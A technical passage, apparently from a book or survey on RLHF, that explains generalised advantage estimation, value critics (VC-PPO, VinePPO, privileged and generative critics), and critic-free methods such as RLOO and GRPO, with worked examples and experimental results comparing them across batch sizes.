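Suppose the policy writes four tokens and the response earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third. For simplicity, there is no KL penalty and no discount on later rewards.

One way to get a token's advantage is to subtract the value before the token from the final reward. This gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The second token gets a positive advantage even though the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after it. Another way is to use the change in the prediction, known as the temporal-difference error:

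δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is zero except at the last token, and the value after the response ends is zero. The four changes are 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two with a number λ between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Working backwards is easiest, because each token's advantage equals that token's change plus λ times the next token's advantage. When λ is 0.5, the last token's advantage is 0.2, the third's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the second's is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and the first's is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

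| Token | Value before it | Change in value | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In generalised advantage estimation, setting λ = 1 makes the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, so a token's advantage is the reward minus the value predicted before that token. With λ = 0, the advantage is only the change in predicted value from before the token to after it.

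A lower λ reduces noise but makes the policy depend more on the critic. Suppose the critic is right that only 30% of continuations after the second token succeed. At λ = 1, that token's advantage is 0.4 when the response succeeds and −0.6 when it fails. The average is −0.3, which is correct, but a single sample can have the wrong sign. At λ = 0, every sample gives −0.3. Now suppose the critic is wrong and 90% of continuations succeed. The average at λ = 1 becomes 0.3, which is correctly positive. At λ = 0, the advantage is still −0.3, however many responses are sampled.

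Only errors in the critic's predictions after a token can bias the policy gradient estimate. An error in the value predicted before the token does not change the average update, because that value is only a baseline. When λ is below 1, the later predictions remain, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that errors in them bias the estimate. Yuan and colleagues claim that even an arbitrary value function adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline term.

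The critic's targets also come from GAE. Each target is the old prediction plus the advantage. At λ = 1, all four targets in the example equal the reward of 1. At λ = 0.5, they are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, because the critic is then learning partly from its own earlier predictions.

### Starting from the reward model

Developers often give a new critic its starting weights by copying the fine-tuned model that the policy starts from, or the reward model when they have one, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The reward model has the advantage that it can already score responses, but it was trained only on finished ones, and a critic mostly judges unfinished ones. In Nikulkov's tests, ordinary reward models ranked unfinished responses with accuracy close to chance.

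Yuan and colleagues found that the reward model systematically gave lower scores to earlier prefixes, which are less complete. A critic copied from it therefore predicted values that rose along the response, as if every token improved the outcome. GAE adds up these rises, so the earliest tokens got the most inflated advantages.

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with such a critic and the usual λ of 0.95. Responses soon became much shorter and less accurate. The resulting model solved 5.6% of AIME problems, while a model trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, solved 35.8%. The checker did not favour short responses, so they attribute the shortening to the advantages.

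Their explanation is that inflated advantages lead the policy to favour early tokens. This is incomplete, because inflation that is the same for every possible next token cancels out on average. The token that ends the response has its advantage inflated more than the others, because that advantage is calculated from the real reward instead of another low prediction. Suppose stopping and continuing both lead to an average reward of 0.5, but the critic predicts 0.2 now and 0.3 after one more token. At λ = 0, stopping has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while continuing has an advantage of only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This difference would shorten responses, though the experiments do not test it directly.

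### What a critic costs and how well it predicts

A critic is usually as large as the policy, and developers have to train it too. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic and its optimiser at 112 GB, which doubles the GPU memory needed for training. Training also requires one pass through the critic to predict values and another to update it.

To test how accurately a critic predicts values, researchers trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. For each reasoning step in a response, they had the policy write 256 continuations and used the share that reached the right answer as a near-exact value. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%.

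Kazemnejad and colleagues also had the policy write five alternative next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic picked the best step little more often than the 20% expected by chance. Its errors grew towards the end of the reasoning, where the text is more varied and less like anything in earlier training. They suspect that the critic had memorised the early steps, which is plausible because each question appeared with 64 responses over the run.

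Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, did not reveal this problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the rewards, so 1 means perfect prediction. These critics scored 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can probably score highly by predicting which problems the policy tends to solve, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO drops the critic and estimates values by sampling. At each reasoning step, the policy generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate. These estimates were within 0.05 of the near-exact value 70% to 90% of the time. Nine samples can't estimate a 50% chance of success that closely (the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56), so most steps must have come from problems that the policy was almost certain to solve or to fail.

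The extra sampling made each iteration take up to twice as long for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time on the larger model and a third of the time on the smaller one. VinePPO used the settings tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates, so the comparison is good evidence that inaccurate values were limiting PPO's performance.

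### Pretraining the critic and choosing lambda

Yuan and colleagues repair the critic instead of replacing it. Their method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy, has it write responses, and trains the critic on the actual rewards until its error levels off. The critic therefore learns to predict rewards from partial responses before its predictions affect the policy. With this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. A hundred pretraining steps worked better than 50 or 150, and they suspect the 150-step run overfitted.

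The second repair addresses how the reward fades over long responses. GAE multiplies the final reward's weight in a token's advantage by λ for every token in between. The usual λ of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. When the only reward comes at the end, a token 100 places earlier receives 0.6% of it. VC-PPO therefore uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, which trains the critic on the actual outcome at every token, and keeps a lower λ for the policy's advantages to limit noise.

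With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Yuan and colleagues describe both repairs as essential, but they give no result for separate lambdas without pretraining, so the table doesn't show how much each repair contributed to the rise from 5.6%. It does show that some bootstrapping helped the policy. At λ = 0.95, practically all the credit for the early tokens of a long response comes from the critic. The 12-point gain over λ = 1 would be hard to explain if the pretrained critic ranked steps at random, as the critic in the VinePPO experiments nearly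 did.

A fixed λ still treats short and long responses differently. *VAPO* (2025), which builds on VC-PPO's two repairs, sets λ according to the length of each response. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the rule for a response of L tokens as

λ = 1 − 1 / (αL)

The constant α sets how much weight the final reward has at the first token, which is about e^(−1/α) for any long response.

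| Response length | Weight at λ = 0.95 | Weight at λ = 0.99 | Weight with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.004% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | practically 0 | 13.5% |

For 10,000 tokens and α = 0.5, λ is 0.9998. Even such a small difference from 1 can matter. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on reasoning puzzles with up to 8,192 tokens and found clearly higher rewards with the lower value. They note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model usually credited with popularising training without a critic, compared only 0.95 and 1. Testing only those two values can make a critic look useless because it skips the range where bootstrapping works.

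### Critics that reason first

An ordinary critic predicts the value in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this limits which value functions a critic can compute, however large it is. Computing a value function can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, while a transformer of fixed depth can solve only a class of problems that theorists widely believe is smaller. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit in principle. The argument concerns the hardest cases, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to judge a typical half-finished proof.

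In one experiment, researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, repeating the training ten times at each size. The errors of ordinary critics hardly changed with size and varied widely between runs. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the critics grew.

Shan and colleagues' generative critic reads the problem and a partial solution, then writes a short analysis ending with a score from 0 to 10, which the training program converts to a value between 0 and 1. Because values depend on the policy, the prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average reward. GPT-5, given the same prompt without further training, predicted poorly, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic.

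The critic first learns the format from analyses written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (outcome − prediction)². The average reward is highest when the prediction equals the policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.79 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.75 for a prediction of 0.5.

In a ranking test like the one in *VinePPO*, the generative critic did better than an ordinary one, and its lead over chance held up better as the number of options grew:

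| Number of possible next segments | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The benefit to the policy was much smaller. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Most of the lead over VC-PPO came from two competition sets with a few dozen problems each, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, though Shan and colleagues report that repeated runs also favoured their method. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. That is a lot of computation for a gain of 1.5 points over VC-PPO, unless the gap keeps widening in longer training as it did during these runs.

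### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Venkatraman and colleagues give it a reference solution, or the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, and call the result a privileged value function. Robotics researchers had already used the idea in simulations, where the critic received the full state of the simulated world while the robot's policy received only a camera image.

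The extra information must not depend on the token whose advantage the critic helps to compute. A reference solution is the same whichever token the policy samples, so the critic's prediction remains a valid baseline. The response's own reward does depend on that token. A critic given that reward as input could predict it exactly, so every advantage at λ = 1 would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. For the same reason, the training program has to record the critic's predictions for a response before it trains the critic on that response.

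Venkatraman and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with λ = 1, where the critic can only reduce noise. The privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all four experiments, beating an ordinary critic in each and a group average wherever they tested one. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled in one cell per turn and the critic was given the completed grid. Without the completed grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled one. When the task was to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but a critic that was given the other three responses did better than both.

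These comparisons matched the number of responses but not the hardware. The runs with a group average used two to four eight-GPU machines, and the runs with a critic used two more. But the critics were trained for only 20 updates before the policy began to train, so longer pretraining might have helped the ordinary critic too.

A second method in *Le Critique*, called TETHER, protects the policy from a critic that has not yet learned much. It mixes the critic's value with the average reward of the other responses to the prompt:

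baseline = (1 − w) · (average reward of the other responses) + w · (critic's value)

The weight w starts at zero. After each batch, the program finds the weight that would have predicted the rewards best and uses a smoothed version of it for the next batch. In the TETHER paper's own experiments, the method did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks and better than the group average on two. It did worse than the group average on Sudoku, even though the weight on the critic ended higher there than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic harms the policy most early in training, and that the policy doesn't fully recover.

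### Combining the repairs

Qi and colleagues looked for a way to make a critic reliable with a single response per prompt. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so any sound method should have brought the reward close to 100%. With standard PPO, the reward rose and then collapsed, even at λ = 1, where errors in the critic can't bias the average update.

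Changing the clipping rule fixed this instability. PPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. DPPO instead sets the same limit on the absolute change in probability for every token. At least some of the instability that developers associate with critics therefore has another source.

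Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and Qi and colleagues used this setting to test changes to the critic and the advantages:

- They bounded the critic's output to the range of possible rewards. An ordinary critic sometimes predicted values below 0 or above 1, although every reward was 0 or 1.
- They trained the critic on actual rewards, as in VC-PPO. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance came close to 1 while training remained unstable, because the critic was largely predicting its own predictions.
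- They stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the policy already solves nearly everything, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and rescaling turns them into full-sized updates.

With these changes in place, they tested the length-adaptive rule from *VAPO*. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 soon declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline this way, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

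The full recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), outperformed a strong critic baseline on about 40,000 mathematics problems and with two mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion parameters. That baseline already used actual rewards as targets and a length-adaptive λ, so the improvement came from bounding the values and leaving the advantages unscaled. BPCO also matched or beat a group average over 16 responses when both used the same total number of responses. Wei and colleagues find that such comparisons depend on batch size and that critics do best in small batches.

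Showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning on both sets of problems. It also raised AIME accuracy with the large set, but with the 1,460 problems AIME accuracy peaked and declined earlier, a sign of overfitting. In another experiment, a judge model scored open-ended responses against a written rubric for each prompt. Giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

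Among the tests of these repairs, the rubric experiment came closest to ordinary RLHF, because all the others used checkable answers. Unlike rubric scores, the scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no fixed range or zero point, and a KL penalty at each token widens the range of possible returns further. Developers training against such a model would have to clip or rescale its scores before bounding the critic in the same way.

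## Replacing the critic with group averages, and when a critic is worth its cost

Developers can avoid training a critic by sampling several responses to each prompt and using their average reward as the baseline. This average adjusts as the policy changes. Subtracting it also removes the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt adds 10 to the average as well. The drawbacks are that this method requires extra sampling and doesn't identify which part of a response earned the reward.

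### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each response with the others in its group. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied the leave-one-out version to RLHF. For K responses to one prompt, the advantage of response k is

Aₖ = Rₖ − (average of the other K − 1 values of R)

where R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the reward model's score minus the penalty. The update is the average of Aₖ · ∇log π(yₖ | x) over the group.

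Leaving a response's own reward out of the group average makes the baseline independent of that response, so the average update stays correct. Including it would do little harm, because Wei and colleagues show that this would only multiply the average update by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of responses in the group, and keep its direction.

An average of a few rewards is a noisy baseline. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the RLOO advantage for a group of K responses has variance σ² · K / (K − 1), compared with σ² for a baseline equal to the prompt's exact value. A group of two doubles the variance, while a group of 16 adds about 7%.

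GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model built by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its advantage is

Aₖ = (rₖ − average of all K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards)

DeepSeek's researchers dropped the critic to save memory and computation, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token may make it hard to learn accurate values for every token. They sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a reward model. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

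Suppose the policy in the three-response example still equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero, and a group of four contains A twice, B once and C once.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group average | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| A | 0 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

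The RLOO advantages are exactly 4/3 times the numbers in the third column, and a developer can absorb this constant factor into the learning rate. GRPO's factor varies from group to group because it depends on the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would produce the same GRPO advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, even though gaps of 0.01 between a reward model's scores are probably noise. The problem is limited when rewards are 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, because a group of 16 with at least one of each has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In every version, the advantages are zero if all the responses in a group have the same reward.

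RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO, which uses PPO's clipping, adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now leave out the penalty.

### One advantage for every token

Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. In the example, B and C start with the same token and then differ, so we can compare the exact token advantages with those RLOO assigns in the group above.

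| Token | Exact advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token shared by B and C | 0.7 | 0.33 in B, 1.67 in C |
| Continuation to B | −0.4 | 0.33 |
| Continuation to C | 0.6 | 1.67 |

The continuation to B gets a positive advantage, although it is the worse choice at that point. This does not bias training, because C's continuation gets a larger advantage, so over many samples the policy shifts towards C. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each continuation. The average update to C's number from a single sampled response is 0.12 with either exact token advantages or exact whole-response advantages. But the update's standard deviation is 0.14 with token advantages and 0.33 with whole-response advantages. A critic that judged partial responses accurately could remove this extra noise, which a group average can't do.

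GRPO can assign different advantages to tokens within a response, without a value estimate, if a process reward model scores each reasoning step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

### The preference loss that matches RLOO

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA show that one form of online preference optimisation produces the same update as RLOO. They extend the squared version of reward-aware preference optimisation to K responses by comparing each response with the average of the others:

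loss = ½ Σₖ [(implicit reward of k − average of the others) − η · (score of k − average of the others)]²

When the scale η is 1, the score minus the implicit reward is R, the penalised reward in RLOO. The expression in square brackets is then −Aₖ, so the loss is half the sum of the squared RLOO advantages:

loss = ½ Σₖ Aₖ²

To find the gradient, consider what happens when one Rₖ changes. It raises Aₖ by the same amount and lowers each of the other advantages by 1/(K − 1) of that amount. Since all the advantages in a group sum to zero, the other advantages sum to −Aₖ, and the derivative of the loss with respect to Rₖ is

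Aₖ + Aₖ / (K − 1) = Aₖ · K / (K − 1)

The policy being trained enters Rₖ only through −β log π(yₖ | x). Therefore

∇loss = −β · K / (K − 1) · Σₖ Aₖ ∇log π(yₖ | x)

Gradient descent reverses the sign, so the resulting update is the RLOO update multiplied by a positive constant. In the group of four, the loss starts at 2.44 and is zero at the optimal policy, where all the penalised rewards are equal.

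With two responses, A₁ = R₁ − R₂ and A₂ = −A₁, and the loss becomes (R₁ − R₂)². This is the reward distillation loss from offline preference optimisation. Training on that loss with two responses sampled from the current policy is RLOO with K = 2.

The match with reinforcement learning depends on sampling responses from the current policy. The same algebra works for a fixed dataset, but the average is then over the dataset's responses, so the update no longer estimates the gradient of the RLHF objective.

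The identity predates its use in language models. *VarGrad* (2020) derives it for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to one that can't be computed directly. The loss is the variance of the log ratio between the two distributions, and its gradient equals a leave-one-out estimate. The unknown normalising constant drops out because adding a constant does not change the variance, just as log Z(x) drops out of the preference loss.

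The KL version of reward-aware preference optimisation gives a different update from RLOO. It turns the four rewards into target shares of 0.083, 0.083, 0.225 and 0.610, while the untrained policy's implicit rewards give each response a share of 0.25. B's target of 0.225 is slightly below its current share, so the update lowers B's probability, whereas RLOO gives B a positive advantage.

Other researchers connect DPO with GRPO for right-or-wrong rewards, but less exactly. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average probability ratios of correct and incorrect responses. GRPO therefore contrasts every correct response with every incorrect one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that DPO and unclipped GRPO use the same gradient for each such pair, multiplied by different positive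 weights. This does not support the paper's conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimisation, because two sums of the same vectors can point in quite different directions if their weights differ.

NVIDIA's result is the closest formal link between preference losses and reinforcement learning without a critic, because the updates match for any group and any rewards. The result does not extend to PPO. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their loss works on whole responses and cannot assign credit to individual tokens. A token-level version would need to estimate how good each partial response is, which is what a critic predicts.

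### The case against critics in RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need PPO's protection against noisy updates. Researchers developed this protection for agents that start from random behaviour. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible next tokens, so its updates should be much less noisy. Bootstrapping from a critic would then introduce bias with little benefit.

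"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) trained Llama 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with the advantage estimator's λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and reward rose with each increase in λ. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Across the paper's datasets and models, a plain policy gradient had win rates 3.2 to 20.3 points above PPO's. RLOO also beat PPO on every dataset.

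These results are stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. The best setting in the λ experiment, λ = 1, still uses a learned critic as a baseline at every token. The experiment did not test values between 0.95 and 1, where later work on long reasoning found that a little bootstrapping helped. RLOO's success is better evidence that RLHF can do without a critic, at least for chat responses and summaries scored by a reward model.

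### How batch size changes the comparison

Most studies compare PPO and GRPO at a single batch size, the number of responses or task attempts in one policy update. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the better method depends on the batch size. They varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

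All methods shared one objective and differed only in how they computed advantages. The objective used PPO's probability ratio but ignored tokens whose ratio was below 0.5 or above 5 instead of clipping the ratio. For most batch sizes, GRPO sampled 16 attempts per prompt. PPO sampled one, so a PPO batch of the same size covered more prompts. The critic learned from actual rewards, and λ followed the length-adaptive rule. With α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, the final reward's weight at the first token was almost zero, 14% and 51%, so a lower α meant more bootstrapping.

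Wei and colleagues explain the comparison through the direction of the update, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's length. They describe each method with two numbers:

- Alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient. It is 1 when they point the same way, and bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic can lower it.
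- The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the estimate from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average update.

For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν / B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while a group average has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

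| Batch size | Expected cosine with the critic | Expected cosine with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The critic gives a better direction in small batches and a worse one in large batches. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which they cross:

B = (c²_critic · ν_group − c²_group · ν_critic) / (c²_group − c²_critic)

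Here the curves cross at a batch size of about 2,170. Less bootstrapping brings the critic's alignment closer to 1, which shrinks the denominator and moves the crossing to a larger batch. If the alignments are equal, the curves approach the same limit and never cross.

Longer tasks should also favour the critic. Wei and colleagues prove that if an attempt earns one reward between 0 and 1 at the end, the variance of the basic policy-gradient estimate is at most proportional to the number of actions. They obtain a similar limit for the noise scale by assuming that the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer. Both are upper limits that do not cover GRPO's group baseline or PPO's bootstrapped advantages, so they motivate the experiments but do not predict their results.

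### GRPO in control tasks

Simulated control tasks take so little compute that the theory can be tested on them directly. Wei and colleagues used Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a jointed figure run. They gave the whole reward at the end of each attempt, as in language tasks, and calculated advantages as Dr. GRPO does. The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied, based on five training runs per setting.

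| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
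| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | GRPO ties from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |

GRPO generally needed larger batches for longer tasks and for HalfCheetah, which has more variables to observe and control. The critic's benefit did not depend on bootstrapping. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

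To check the explanation, they estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts and compared it with updates from ordinary batches. The formula predicted the expected cosine between the two with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 in HalfCheetah, and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, the task where the critic helped most, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO between updates 500 and 5,000, but it had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not always reduce noise.

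An earlier study, *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer advantage for critics. It compared PPO with GRPO and other simple baselines on five control tasks, with ten training runs per setting. PPO with a critic did substantially better on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. There, PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, perhaps because it was untuned. GRPO did about as well as a baseline that subtracts the batch's average reward.

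GRPO had several disadvantages in this study. Its groups combined attempts from different starting states, so a good result could reflect an easy start instead of good actions. This may explain why groups of 8 generally worked better than larger ones. GRPO also updated only after complete attempts, while standard PPO updated after 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations. These tasks give rewards along the way, but GRPO combined them into one number for the whole attempt.

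That last choice hurt GRPO most in HalfCheetah, where every attempt runs for the full time. GRPO learned nothing useful there until de Oliveira and colleagues reduced the weight of later rewards by 10% per step. They suggest that critic-free methods work better for language models because responses have a clear end, where the reward usually comes, and the policy is already competent. The newer experiments support part of this explanation. GRPO caught up in most settings when groups shared a starting state and batches were much larger.

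### Mathematics and terminal tasks

The mathematics experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model from Alibaba, and 10,000 problems with checkable answers. Wei and colleagues trained each version three times and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
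| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best PPO version beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO matched the PPO versions with light bootstrapping and beat the one with heavy bootstrapping. This fits the idea that a large batch cannot correct a biased update direction. At the smallest batch sizes, each GRPO group had only two or four responses, so its baseline was also noisiest there.

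Part of the improvement down each column comes from extra data. Every run had the same number of updates, so a run with a batch of 4,096 trained on about a thousand times as many responses as one with a batch of 4.

For longer tasks, Qwen3.5-4B worked in a terminal, issuing commands and reading their output for up to 64 turns. Hidden tests of the result determined the reward. The scores below are averages over two benchmarks. Before training, the model averaged 18.0%.

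| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller sizes, and all three versions tied at 2,048. GRPO again needed a larger batch than in mathematics, but the two experiments also differ in model, data and training setup, so we can't attribute the change to task length alone.

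The terminal results are also less certain because each version had only one training run. The reported standard errors come from repeating the evaluation eight times, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs. The mathematics results, with three runs each, are better evidence that the lead shrinks as batches grow.

Unlike ordinary critics, these critics received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state in terminal tasks. Wei and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with an ordinary critic. At the last token, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards and the ordinary one 53%, yet the policies' accuracy on validation problems differed by at most 0.9 points. This test used α = 1.5, the setting that relies least on bootstrapping. It didn't measure how much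 the hidden information helped with heavier bootstrapping or in the terminal tasks, where PPO had its largest lead.

### When a critic saves computation

A critic adds computation to every update, but it can save more than it adds if it allows smaller batches. In the terminal experiment, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed a batch of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. At a batch of 2,048, the scores tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less computation than the two PPO versions. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch of 1,024 had the highest average score and used less computation than any run with a batch of 4,096.

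The estimates exclude the critic's initial training, which all PPO runs on the same task shared. This training took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks and 0.5 for mathematics. For a developer who needs only one terminal run, adding it raises PPO's total from 91 GPU-hours to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude processor time for the simulated computers. That time grows with the number of attempts, so including it would favour small batches and therefore PPO.

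The critic is therefore most useful when attempts take a lot of compute or money. Generating them took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal experiment, and agents may also use paid tools or need a judge model to assess their work. A group average also requires several attempts from the same starting point, which is impractical for some tasks. A text prompt is easy to repeat, but an agent working in a live system may not be able to return to an earlier state.

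A developer with enough compute for large batches has little reason to train a critic when responses are short and take little compute to sample. Wei and colleagues do not identify the batch size at which to drop the critic. They tested only one starting model on each language task, did not vary the critic's size, and used the same policy learning rate at every batch size, although the best rate may change with batch size.

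Their language-model experiments also used checkable rewards rather than a learned reward model. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model varies from prompt to prompt. A critic has to learn this variation, while subtracting the group average cancels it exactly. This gives group averages a further advantage in ordinary RLHF and may be one reason RLOO did well there.

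## Models that serve as both reward model and critic

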